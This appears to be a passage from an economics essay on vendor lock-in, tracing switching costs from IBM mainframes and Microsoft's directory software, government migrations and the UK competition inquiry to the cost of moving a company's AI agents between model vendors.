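Greenstein concludes that an office with only an older IBM system behaved as if IBM were not its incumbent. Software for IBM's old 1400 series did not transfer easily to the 360. IBM offered an emulator that let the 360 run the old software, but it used the new hardware inefficiently, and government auditors recommended redesigning the software instead. These offices faced conversion work whether they stayed with IBM or left, much like Lotus users moving from DOS to Windows. In the 1993 published version, Greenstein suggested that this might be the first econometric measurement of how incompatibility affects competition.

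The size of an office's investment in its incumbent made little difference. Greenstein's explanation is that most of the switching cost may come from setting up an operating system and training staff, which an office has to do even for one machine. The finding fits poorly with the idea that lock-in keeps growing with use, but spending and computing capacity only roughly measure how many programs an office would have had to rewrite.

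The model cannot separate switching costs from satisfaction, since an office may return to a vendor because it was happy with its last machine. For satisfaction to be the whole explanation, owners of a 360 must have liked IBM much more than owners of a 1400 did. That is possible, because the 1400s were old, but incompatibility is the more direct explanation.

A later study, *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (Greenstein, 1997), uses the histories of computer users who had run into incompatible systems. Operating systems and application software caused most of the switching costs. Buyers had some control over these costs, and those who thought ahead changed how they wrote programs, maintained equipment and ran tenders. For example, a programmer who avoids functions that only one vendor supports makes it easier to switch vendors later.

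### Free security upgrades for US agencies

In 2021 Microsoft found a way to pay the federal government's switching costs. Most of what follows comes from a November 2024 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, based partly on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees.

Many federal workers had a Microsoft licence called the G3. The G5, which included advanced security tools, cost nearly 60% more, and agencies had resisted it for years because they already bought similar tools from other companies. Then Russian hackers broke into several agencies in the SolarWinds attack, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. President Biden asked technology companies for help, and Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It gave agencies the G5 upgrade free for up to a year and sent consultants to install it and train staff.

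The consultants mattered because a free product alone had not been enough. Earlier that year, Microsoft had offered agencies a free trial of a single security tool, but fewer accepted than the company wanted. Karan Sondhi, a former salesperson, said customers might not use even free software because installing it and retraining staff was so much trouble.

A free year can change an agency's choice even when prices stay the same. In a hypothetical example, an agency pays $100 a year per user for the G3 and $50 for other companies' security tools, while the G5 costs $160. Installing either set of tools and training staff costs a one-time $60 per user. Over three years, the agency would spend $450 per user on its current setup and $540 if it moved to the G5, so it doesn't move. But once Microsoft has installed the G5 at its own expense and the agency has given up its old tools, three more years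 of the G5 cost $480 per user and going back costs $510, so the agency keeps the G5.

Microsoft's salespeople encouraged agencies to drop those tools by pointing out that the G5 made them redundant. Executives at the security vendors Trellix and Proofpoint told ProPublica that their companies had lost federal business as a result. According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies also upgraded.

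Several lawyers thought the offer should not have happened. Federal rules generally require competition and forbid gifts from contractors. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the free upgrades might have broken the rule on gifts, though he knew of no earlier case applying it this way. Microsoft treated the upgrades as a 100% discount on existing contracts. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how Microsoft packages Office with security and cloud products.

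Microsoft replied that its only goal had been to answer an urgent request from the administration. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said agencies were free to use other vendors and Microsoft had no guarantee that they would pay later. He said they kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors and considered the upgrade crucial.

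The renewals fit both accounts. An agency that was delighted with the G5 and one that could not face removing it would both have paid, and nobody ran a comparison with agencies that had to pay from the start. Some of the critics also have an interest in the matter, since Sondhi now works for Trellix. The evidence about Microsoft's expectations is stronger. Former staff told ProPublica that a vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would become paying users, and that sales teams expected few to undo the installation. Microsoft called forecasting a normal part of business. (AI vendors have since made near-free offers of their own to governments.)

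### Prudence, habit and fear of blame

Preferring the incumbent can be rational, because the buyer already knows how the product behaves and avoids paying for conversion, retraining and another security review. The mainframe results support this explanation best, because IBM's advantage disappeared where buyers had to convert even if they stayed with IBM. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, gave a similar reason for choosing the G5, saying "we knew it worked".

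Habit can keep customers with a supplier even when switching is easy. The orange juice study by Dubé and colleagues found something like this among households, which have nothing to convert when they change brands. Habit is harder to find in large computer purchases. Federal offices with older IBM machines would also have favoured IBM if they had bought out of habit, but they did not. Habit may matter more when nobody holds a competition. *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* (Greenstein, 1995) found that extensive experience with an incumbent influenced whether agencies held one. But agencies may also have had good reasons to skip a competition whose winner they could predict.

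Career risk creates a conflict between the manager's interest and the company's. Suppose a new supplier would save the company $200,000 but has a 5% chance of failing and causing $1 million of damage. Switching would gain the company $150,000 on average, but the manager who approves it may get little credit for the saving and all the blame for a failure, and so may sensibly refuse. The old industry saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM describes this caution.

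The saying that "nobody ever got fired for buying IBM" is much better known than any evidence for it. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied more than half of the large-scale computer users in the United States as they replaced mainframes with networks of smaller machines. They tested several popular explanations for users' choices and rejected both vendor lock-in and obstruction by IT departments protecting their position. Fear of blame may still influence other purchases. Surveys of buyers' stated preference for incumbents cannot settle the question, because a cautious manager and one afraid of blame would give the same answer. In the federal government of the 1970s, fear may even have discouraged officials from choosing IBM, the incumbent, because they could expect extra paperwork and a delay from Congress if they did.

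## Servers, directories and the measured cost of leaving Microsoft

Most companies that run on Windows keep a central record of their staff and computers in a Microsoft program called Active Directory, or in its successor, Entra ID, which Microsoft runs for them in the cloud. Employees rarely notice these directories, but email, shared files and many programs from other companies use them to check who may sign in. A company can therefore replace its word processor and still depend heavily on Microsoft.

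### What the directory does

Active Directory arrived with Windows 2000. It holds an account for every employee and every PC, and it sorts them into groups such as "payroll" or "Leeds office". Servers called domain controllers keep copies of it. Signing in works roughly like this:

1. An employee types a password, and the PC asks a domain controller to check it. If the password is right, the domain controller sends back an encrypted ticket that lasts for several hours.
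2. When the employee opens a shared folder, the PC uses this ticket to get a second one, meant for the file server. The second ticket lists the employee's groups.
3. The file server compares those groups with the folder's list of permissions and either opens the folder or refuses.

Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, looks up mailboxes in the same directory. The IT department also uses the directory to send settings to every PC, such as one that locks the screen after ten minutes.

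Entra ID, called Azure Active Directory until 2023, does a similar job for cloud software. For example, when an employee opens Slack, Slack sends the browser to Entra ID, which verifies the employee's identity and returns a signed message confirming it. Entra ID can also block users whose laptops lack the latest security updates. Every Microsoft 365 customer has Entra ID because Microsoft 365 keeps its accounts there. Many companies also run Active Directory and copy accounts from one to the other.

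### Replacing it

If a company with 1,000 employees moves from Microsoft's directory, Entra ID, to another firm's, it can easily create the new accounts. But Entra ID does not let customers export passwords, so all 1,000 employees have to choose new ones and register their phones again for the second sign-in step.

File permissions are harder because Windows records them against a long identification number, not a name, and the new directory gives every employee and group a different number. The IT department has to match the old numbers to the new ones on every file server, or payroll staff will lose access to their folders or, less noticeably, someone else will gain it. It must also rewrite the settings it sends to PCs, then reconnect and test every application. Meanwhile, the company is running two directories and has to close a departing employee's account in both.

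The bill therefore has roughly this form:

**cost of replacement = fixed cost + (cost per employee × employees) + (cost per application × applications)**

With an invented fixed cost of $150,000, $60 per employee and $4,000 per application, the 1,000-employee company would pay:

| Connected applications | Cost of replacing the directory |
|---|---|
| 20 | $290,000 |
| 100 | $610,000 |
| 200 | $1,010,000 |

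No manager approves the million-dollar cost of leaving Microsoft, because it builds up one application at a time. Connecting another application may take an administrator an afternoon, and it is usually a good idea because staff have one fewer password and the company can cut off a departing employee's access everywhere at once. Each connection also adds $4,000 to the cost of leaving, which doesn't appear in anyone's budget.

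A flat $4,000 is too simple, though. Many newer applications use open sign-in standards, and an administrator can point one of them at a new directory in an hour or two. Old programs that accept only a Windows sign-in would account for most of the cost. A company can also put a separate sign-in service, such as Okta, in front of its applications so that they no longer depend directly on Microsoft, although it will still need Entra ID accounts if it keeps Microsoft 365. In Greenstein's study of federal mainframes, the size of an office's investment made little difference to its loyalty, which suggests the fixed cost may matter more than the table implies.

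### The European Commission and the server protocols

In 1998 Sun Microsystems, which sold servers running its own version of the Unix operating system, asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make these servers work fully with Windows PCs and Active Directory. Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the European Commission.

The dispute was about protocols, the rules for the messages that computers send each other. Windows 2000 used a public protocol, Kerberos, for its sign-in tickets, but Microsoft put the list of an employee's groups in a part of the ticket that the public standard left open. Without Microsoft's specifications, a rival's server could confirm who the employee was but could not send a Windows machine the group list it needed to determine what that employee was allowed to open, so the server could not replace a domain controller.

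In March 2004 the Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominance in PC operating systems. It fined the company €497 million, partly for tying Media Player to Windows, and gave it 120 days to disclose the protocols to makers of competing work group servers, the machines that share files, run printers and manage accounts for an office. The Commission estimated that Microsoft already had at least 60% of that market.

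Microsoft argued that the disclosure order would take away its reason to innovate and let rivals clone its products. The European Union's Court of First Instance rejected this argument in September 2007, reasoning that a specification only describes the messages a server must send and receive, and a competitor still has to write the software that produces them. The court also relied on surveys in which buyers rated competing servers above Windows for reliability and security but valued how well Windows servers worked with their PCs. It upheld the order and the fine, and struck out only the Commission's arrangements for a monitoring trustee.

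Getting usable documents took almost as long as the case. The Commission fined Microsoft another €280.5 million in 2006 because the documentation was incomplete, and €899 million in 2008 because the company had charged too much for it (a court later cut this to €860 million). Microsoft had first asked for nearly 3% of a licensee's product revenue, plus any patent fee. By October 2007 it had lowered its demand to a single payment of €10,000.

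One of the buyers was a foundation acting for Samba, a free program that lets Linux and Unix servers share files with Windows PCs. Samba's developers had spent years working out Microsoft's protocols by watching the traffic between machines. In 2008 Microsoft published the documents, and in December 2012 the developers released Samba 4.0, which could act as a domain controller for Windows PCs.

Because of the decision, a company can now run an Active Directory domain without buying a Windows server, and its PCs will behave much as before. But by 2012 companies had been connecting other systems to Microsoft's own version for over a decade, and few had a reason to replace something that worked. Entra ID has since reduced the value of the remedy, because the published protocols let anyone build a compatible server but don't let anyone else run the service in which Microsoft 365 keeps its accounts.

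### Three organisations that left

Public bodies provide the best evidence on the cost of leaving Microsoft, because they have to explain their spending. Munich, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein and the French Gendarmerie, a national police force, replaced large parts of their Microsoft software with free alternatives. The figures below are the organisations' own.

| | Munich | Schleswig-Holstein | Gendarmerie |
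|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 15,000 PCs | About 30,000 workplaces and over 40,000 mailboxes | Over 100,000 PCs |
| Timing | Decided 2003–04, completed 2013 | Decided 2024, still under way | Office software from 2005, Linux from 2008 |
| Cost or saving | €23 million, against €34 million for Microsoft | €9 million one-off spending in 2026, against €15 million saved on licences | 40% lower cost of running a PC |
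| Result | Council voted in 2017 to return to Windows | LibreOffice on nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax offices by December 2025 | Linux on 97% of PCs by 2024 |

#### Munich

Munich began its LiMux project because Microsoft was ending support for Windows NT 4.0 and the city had to move its PCs to a new operating system anyway. It chose Linux and OpenOffice (later LibreOffice) and wrote its own program to manage letter templates and forms. The work took about a decade and cost roughly €1,500 per PC by the city's figures.

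A study that Microsoft commissioned from Hewlett-Packard estimated that LiMux cost about €61 million and that staying with Microsoft would have cost €17 million. Its figures differ from the city's partly because Hewlett-Packard priced Windows XP and Office 2003, while the city assumed it would have had to pay for newer versions. The cost of leaving looks much smaller when a customer would have had to upgrade anyway, as with Lotus users who moved from DOS to Windows.

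In February 2017 the council voted to prepare for a return to Windows, and that November it approved about €50 million for new Windows PCs. People still disagree about why. Dieter Reiter, the mayor from 2014, and others at city hall cited unhappy staff and trouble with documents from outside. Some departments had also kept Windows because their specialist programs ran on nothing else, so the city was supporting two systems.

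Supporters of LiMux blamed politics. Reiter had called himself a Microsoft fan, and Microsoft moved its German headquarters into the city in 2016. But Microsoft had announced this in 2013, before Reiter took office, and nobody has shown that the move influenced the vote. The head of the city's IT service said in 2017 that he saw no compelling technical reason to go back.

The consulting firm Accenture, which the city hired to review its IT, found that the most serious problems were organisational. Responsibility was split among many departments, some of which ran outdated versions of the software. This explanation seems the most convincing, partly because Accenture works closely with Microsoft and had no obvious interest in excusing Linux. It also means that changing the operating system again would not have fixed the main problem. Still, some staff really could not open forms properly, and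 even a well-run IT department would have received badly converted Word files.

#### Schleswig-Holstein

Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft products one at a time. In October 2025 it finished moving its email from Exchange and Outlook to Open-Xchange and Thunderbird. The move took about six months and involved more than 100 million messages and calendar entries. Users, including the courts, complained of outages and delayed email, and the digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, acknowledged mistakes.

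The state's December 2025 figures imply savings on licences would cover the €9 million of one-off spending in about seven months. That excludes any money it spent before 2026 and the working hours staff lost. An opposition politician objected that installing LibreOffice on 80% of workplaces did not mean 80% of employees could work properly with it. Much of the remaining 20% of workplaces was held up by specialist programs that call on Word or Excel directly.

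The state's plan also includes replacing Windows with Linux and Active Directory with an open directory, but it put the office programs and email first. The €15 million saving is therefore weak evidence about the cost of replacing the directory.

#### The Gendarmerie

The Gendarmerie changed its applications before its operating system. Its staff began to use OpenOffice in 2005, and then the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird email program, all on Windows. When the force began moving to Linux in 2008, they were already used to these programs. The force was also facing a move from Windows XP to Vista, and Xavier Guimard, one of the officers in charge of IT, said Vista would have required retraining too. He thought the biggest differences in Linux were the icons and the games.

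The Gendarmerie had other advantages over Munich. One national command decided for every station, and its engineers had built their own sign-on system, LemonLDAP::NG, so web applications did not depend on Microsoft to verify logins. It also moved gradually and was still converting PCs ten years after it started. Any of these could explain its success, but so few large organizations have left Microsoft that there is no good way to tell which mattered most.

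### The UK investigation

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has spent much of 2026 examining how hard it is for ordinary customers to leave Microsoft. On 16 October it proposed to give the company "strategic market status", a legal label for a company with substantial and entrenched market power. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) covers what the regulator calls Microsoft's business software ecosystem. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use it, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026).

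The proposal covers five activities:

- PC operating systems
- productivity suites, such as Microsoft 365
- security software
- server operating systems
- relational database management systems, which store structured records such as orders and payments

According to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* (2026), security software includes Active Directory, Entra ID, the device manager Intune and the antivirus program Defender. The CMA's *Investigation Notice* treats the five activities as potentially one, because customers combine them into a single work environment. The grouping matters because Microsoft's position looks weaker when each product is considered separately. A customer can buy another database or antivirus program, but it has to work with the rest of that environment.

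#### Switching and bundling

Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the CMA found Microsoft had a "strong position" in every area it examined and attributed this to the barriers customers face when they switch. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, adds that the regulator said Microsoft's commercial practices and the advantages of integration push customers towards more of its products. The CMA worries that customers will not look at a competing product when the bundle already includes something similar. It also plans to examine whether rivals to Copilot can compete on equal terms.

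The regulator hired Jigsaw Research to study how Microsoft's British customers choose software and whether they could switch, according to the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). Customers and competitors also submitted evidence in June. Computer Weekly's *The £1,100 lock-in* describes a December 2025 survey by Jisc, the digital agency for British colleges and universities, in which 74% of institutions reported that leaving Microsoft, even partly, was not viable. Some 53% ran entirely on the A5 licence, an education bundle that includes security tools, and 62% had spent more on Microsoft than the year before.

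The 74% figure measures opinion, and most of those institutions have presumably never tried to leave. Schleswig-Holstein might have given the same answer ten years ago. But a belief that leaving is impossible protects an incumbent almost as well as a real obstacle does, because a customer who holds it never asks a rival for a quote.

An independent researcher found something similar in procurement records from 24 English local authorities. The researcher wrote that a competing supplier "never reaches a moment at which the customer is actively choosing", because the council already has Microsoft's version under an existing agreement. The much smaller Killinghall Parish Council wanted only Teams for its ten users, but discovered that the full program required email accounts hosted by Microsoft. It now pays £1,100 a year.

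The June responses also include early evidence on the European commitments over Teams. Element, a British company that sells a competing messaging program, told the CMA it had seen no switching as a result of the lower price for suites without Teams. Element has an interest in saying so because it wants stronger rules, but the small price differences make its claim believable.

Computer Weekly's *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* reports that about 25 of the 32 published June responses favoured designation. That ratio shows little about customers in general, because many of the respondents compete with Microsoft and a satisfied company has no reason to write to a regulator.

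#### Cloud licences

Companies increasingly rent servers from cloud providers instead of buying them, and many run Windows Server and Microsoft's database, SQL Server, on the rented machines. Microsoft owns one of the largest providers, Azure. Azure's main competitors, Amazon and Google, need licences from Microsoft to offer the same software.

According to the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns against Microsoft's terms, the CMA found in an earlier inquiry that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for these programs than it charged its own customers. Suppose Azure rents out a server for £100 a month and adds £60 for SQL Server. If Microsoft charges Amazon £75 for the same licence, Amazon has to rent out an equivalent server for £85, £15 less than Azure, to match Azure's total of £160. Microsoft still collects £75 from Amazon, even though it lost the customer.

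University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) reports that the CMA found Microsoft had the ability and the incentive to shut rivals out of cloud services in this way, and that competition had suffered. The CMA found that the foreclosure was partial, meaning that Microsoft's terms weaken its rivals without driving them out. The inquiry recommended the investigation that is now under way instead of imposing a remedy itself.

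Estimates of the cost to customers are rough. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, put it at about £60 million a year for the British public sector. According to one anonymous respondent, the sector spent £1.9 billion on Microsoft licences in 2024–25. The £60 million estimate is about 3% of that, though it covers only some of the products. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade association, cited surveys in which more than 85% of decision-makers said they would be more willing to switch or combine cloud providers if they could transfer their licences at no extra cost.

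Microsoft and Amazon announced changes to their cloud services in March 2026. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) reviews what they have done and concludes that they could do more. In November the CMA asked cloud developers how they use identity and access management, which does the work of a directory in the cloud.

#### Microsoft's response

Microsoft (2026) told the regulator in June that the products under review were really of five separate kinds, all of which faced intense competition. It named Google Workspace, Apple's macOS, Linux, the free database PostgreSQL and Okta as alternatives. It also pointed out that Linux ran on more than two-thirds of the processor cores its customers rented on Azure, and argued that AI was making business software easier to build.

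The point about Linux is strong for server operating systems. A company setting up a new website does not need Windows, and most such companies evidently choose something else. The point is weaker for the office network, because a company can run its website on Linux and still use Active Directory for its staff. Okta's success is better evidence there, since Okta competes with Entra ID for part of the same job.

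The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that Microsoft called the scope too broad and objected to treating commercial success as proof of entrenched power. Google and the Open Cloud Coalition, a group of cloud and technology companies, supported designation, which would benefit them both. One large customer, which had written anonymously in June, said the features that made Microsoft's products work well together also made them harder to leave.

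The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027 whether to designate Microsoft. Designation would allow the regulator to draw up rules on licensing, bundling and compatibility, each of which would need a separate process. It would not imply wrongdoing or change anyone's contract. The 2004 server decision, which Google cites in its response as a precedent for acting promptly, is mainly a warning about delay, since Samba's substitute for a domain controller came out fourteen years after Sun complained.

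## What ties a company to an AI vendor

A company can sometimes change its AI model by editing one line of code. That works for a program that only sends a question to a vendor's API and displays the answer. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds has far more built around the model, and its developers designed most of that for one vendor's model.

The table lists what a company can build up around a model. A prompt is the set of written instructions the company's software sends to the model with each request. Fine-tuning is extra training on the company's own examples.

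| Layer | What builds up | What moving takes | What reduces the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calls | Code that names one vendor's models and settings | Changing the names and settings | A gateway that accepts one request format for many vendors |
| Prompts | Wording that suits one model | Testing all of them and rewriting some | Tools that translate prompts |
| Test suite | Sample questions with acceptable answers | Almost nothing | Keeping it outside the vendor's platform |
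| Fine-tuned model | A trained copy of the vendor's model | Training again on another model | Keeping the examples, or tuning an open-weight model |
| Cached context | A processed copy of text that requests repeat | Nothing | – |
| Document index | A searchable version of the company's documents | Indexing them again | Keeping the index in the company's own database |
| Harness and connectors | Links to order, billing and other systems | Adapting and testing each link | The Model Context Protocol, harnesses that run many models |
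| Memory | Notes on customers, past cases and corrections | Exporting, converting and checking them | Storing notes as plain text in the company's own database |
| Permissions and audit logs | Rules on what the agent may do, and records of what it did | Recreating the rules and archiving the records | The company's own sign-in system, open log formats |
| Staff habits | A sense of what to ask and when to distrust the answer | Some weeks of practice | Products that all take plain language |

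Some of these ties are weak. Vendors charge less for text they have just processed, such as ten pages of instructions at the start of every request, but a new vendor caches that text on the first request. Replacing a document index is also fairly cheap. Software that searches by meaning uses a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and a different model can't use those numbers, so the documents have to be indexed again. If a company has a million pages of 500 tokens each and pays a hypothetical $0.10 per million tokens, this costs $50. The company also has to spend time checking that searches still find the right pages.

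Fine-tuning ties a company to a vendor more strongly, because a vendor that keeps its models closed does not hand over the trained copy. The company is left with only its training examples if it switches vendors or if the vendor retires the underlying model.

The best measure of how much code depends on a model is how much code projects change when the model is retired. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) collected 3,933 code changes that public projects made to deal with the shutdown of an OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. The median change added 6 lines in programs that only send prompts, 63 in agents, 155 in programs that search documents and 693 in programs with a fine-tuned model. Among the changes that two people checked by hand, prompt-only programs needed 7 lines and the other kinds between 224 and 411. A company that changes vendor would probably need to do more work than these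 figures suggest, because most of the projects moved to a newer model from the same vendor and line counts leave out testing time.

About 94% of the projects had written the model's name directly into their source code, and only 3% already used a gateway or something similar. Kim concludes that a gateway makes the fix smaller, but the medians don't show this. Projects with a gateway added 20 lines, compared with 8 for projects without one, though larger programs are probably more likely to have a gateway.

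### Do prompts carry over?

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested eleven candidates. Two failed because they could not keep to the required output format. A third, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had the same problem until Verint added a few examples to the prompt.

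Verint chose Qwen3-32B and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. With a nearly unchanged prompt, Qwen3-32B scored about 10 percentage points higher than the old model on Verint's own test questions, and Nova 2 Lite scored about 5 points higher. Verint also tried rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools, and got no clear improvement. The samples were small, and a newer model may have been good enough to make up for a prompt that didn't suit it. Still, the prompt evidently did little to tie Verint to its old model.

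Tursio, whose product turns questions in English into database queries, had slightly more trouble. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 took instructions more literally. For example, when a user asked for a trend "over time", it no longer sorted the results by date unless the prompt told it to. After Tursio rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

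A larger Amazon study, *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models could extract details such as screen size and colour from 128,000 product records. It compared a prompt copied word for word from another model with a version that software had adapted to the new one. On text alone, the adapted prompts scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher out of 100. The meaning of the instructions carried over well, and most of the changes involved output formats and each vendor's conventions. Adapting a prompt by hand took about 60 person-days per model, compared with 2 using the software. That is a lot of labour for a gain of about one point, and the adapted prompts also made each request about three times as expensive on the two Claude models.

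Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, sound much more worried and call the loss from reusing prompts "common and severe". They compare a reused prompt with one optimised for the new model, which is a harder test than whether the old prompt still works. Other studies of optimised prompts also find that the benefit of tuning travels badly:

- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one of eleven models lowered the accuracy of the others by 1.4% on average, compared with leaving those models' prompts alone.
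- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a tuned prompt to another model helped in 31 of 49 cases and hurt in 16.
- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less.

An ordinary prompt will probably work on a rival's model, but a company that has spent months tuning a prompt may lose the improvement if it switches.

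Averages like these can hide many changes in individual results, which is why companies have to test prompts even though most will turn out to be fine. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed if the chance of a correct answer moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. Between 12% and 24% of the questions changed with each upgrade. On hard mathematics, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 but did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models were inconsistent, so routine customer questions should change less. But these were upgrades within one vendor's product line, and switching vendors may change more.

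### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

An agent needs connections to other software, and each vendor used to have its own way of describing them. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after shared software. It works like this:

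1. The company puts a small program, called an MCP server, in front of a system such as its order database.
2. The agent's harness asks the server what it can do. The server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description in words and the inputs it needs. One tool might look up an order and need an order number.
3. The harness passes the list to the model. When the model needs an order, it replies with the tool's name and the number.
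4. The harness sends that request to the server and gives the model the result.

An MCP server connects to the harness rather than directly to the model, so it can work with any vendor's model. Linking 30 systems to three vendors' agents could take 90 connectors without a standard, but with MCP it takes 30 servers, plus MCP support in each of the three harnesses.

MCP does not make the models equally good at using the tools. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in up to six harnesses on three sets of computer tasks, for 66 combinations in all. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 57% in a harness called OpenHands and 30% in one called PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, completing 60% of the tasks there and 49% in OpenHands. Each result comes from one scored run per task, so Claude's eight-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands,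 a difference of five tasks, could be luck. Its 30-point deficit in PI is hard to attribute to luck.

Much of the difference came from how the harness handled mistakes. PI sets no time limit on commands, so if a model started one that never finished, the agent waited. GPT usually set its own time limits. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, often left out part of a tool request, and OpenHands ended 48 of Kimi's runs after the model repeated the same faulty request several times. Kimi got its highest score on each of the three sets of tasks with a harness called openJiuwen.

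Harnesses tuned for one model tend to help others. *HarnessCompass* (2026) developed its harness with GPT-5.4, and without further changes it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. The harness in *MemoHarness* (2026) improved all six other models tested, and the one in *Harness^2* (2026) improved three others by 0.3 to 17.3 points. But in *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one open-weight model cut another's success rate by 12.2 points, and each model gained most from its own harness.

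A customer-service agent also has to follow company rules when a customer pushes back. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested this with three open-weight models, which followed their rules 94% to 97% of the time. Swapping one model for another changed the rate by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. That is small on a benchmark, but a company with hundreds of thousands of conversations a month would want to know about it before putting a new model in front of customers.

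### Moving a customer-service agent

Suppose a company's agent uses 200 prompts and 30 connectors to handle 200,000 conversations a month. The model costs $0.20 per conversation, or $480,000 a year. Switching to a rival vendor's model that costs 30% less would save $144,000 a year on model fees.

The table estimates the hours needed to switch vendors and the hours needed to upgrade to the current vendor's next model. The company will eventually have to upgrade because vendors retire old models. At Verint this has happened about once a year. All the hours are assumptions, although the 25 prompts that need repair after an upgrade are within the range Xu and Wu's results would suggest (9 to 30 out of 200).

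| Task | Assumption | Upgrade, same vendor | Move to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test prompts | 2 hours each | 400 | 400 |
| Repair prompts | 6 hours each, for 25 or 50 prompts | 150 | 300 |
| Test connectors | 4 hours each | 120 | 120 |
| Repair connectors | 15 hours each, for none or 6 | 0 | 90 |
| Permissions and audit logs | 3 hours per connector | 0 | 90 |
| Security and contract review | One new supplier | 0 | 200 |
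| Supervised trial with real customers | Same for both | 200 | 200 |
| **Total hours** | | **870** | **1,400** |

At $100 an hour, the move costs $140,000, and the saving pays for it in just under a year. If the company waits until its current model is about to retire, it has to spend $87,000 even if it stays with its vendor. Moving then costs only $53,000 more, which it recovers in four or five months. Lotus users faced the same choice when they left DOS for Windows, but AI vendors force it on their customers far more often. But only about 8% of the projects in Kim's sample changed vendor when their model was retired.

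The result depends a good deal on the connectors. If they don't use MCP and the company has to spend 25 hours rebuilding each one, the total rises to 1,940 hours and the payback period to 16 months. Software like Amazon's could cut the 300 hours of prompt repair to about 10. It would save little of the 400 hours of re-testing, because Amazon had a correct answer for every record, and customer conversations rarely come with one. Verint compared five automatic measures of whether an answer was right with human judgement. The best one accepted about 38% of the wrong answers on Verint's own questions.

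Small differences in quality matter more than any of this. If the new agent resolves 1% fewer conversations, and it costs $5 to have a person handle each of those, the company loses $120,000 a year, which is most of its saving. The risk of such a loss is a good reason to spend so many hours on testing.

In the example of the 1,000-seat company, the cost of retraining rose with the number of employees. Here, most of the work of switching is the same whether the agent handles 200,000 conversations a month or 20,000. A company with 20,000 would save only $14,400 a year and need almost ten years to recover the cost of switching. An AI vendor's largest customers therefore have the most reason to leave, although they are also the most likely to negotiate a discount.

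### Which of Microsoft's ties are missing

AI vendors have no equivalent of the Word file format. A law firm that drafts a contract with Claude can send it to a client that uses GPT, and the client receives an ordinary document. Companies don't have to use the same model as their customers or auditors. The network effect that kept companies on Office, even when they could have afforded the retraining, is therefore very weak for AI models. It could grow if companies' agents began to deal directly with each other and a vendor made its own agents work best together, but the main protocols for this are open so far.

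AI vendors also mostly lack the applications barrier that protected Windows. A developer who writes an MCP server can reach the users of every large AI vendor, which is roughly what Netscape and Sun hoped to offer with Navigator and Java. Microsoft fought that idea, whereas Anthropic's rivals adopted MCP within months. Spulber's argument that sellers often prefer compatibility fits AI vendors better than it fit Microsoft, because no AI vendor had an installed base large enough to gain from keeping the others out.

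OpenAI and Anthropic also have no equivalent of the PC makers that installed Windows, though Google can at least add Gemini to the office programs it already sells. The AI vendors don't run the directory that holds a company's user accounts and groups, either. Employees at many companies sign in to ChatGPT or Claude with their Microsoft accounts, so these companies can drop either product without changing their accounts or groups.

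That leaves ordinary switching costs, like the 1,400 hours in the example, which on their own usually leave room for several suppliers.

### Learning from customer data

Data is the best candidate for a substitute. If a vendor's product improves as more customers use it, the improvement attracts still more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, call this data-enabled learning and distinguish two forms. With across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for all of them. With within-user learning, it improves the product only for the customer it came from, as when a thermostat learns what time a household gets up. Within-user learning creates a switching cost for existing customers but does not help win new ones.

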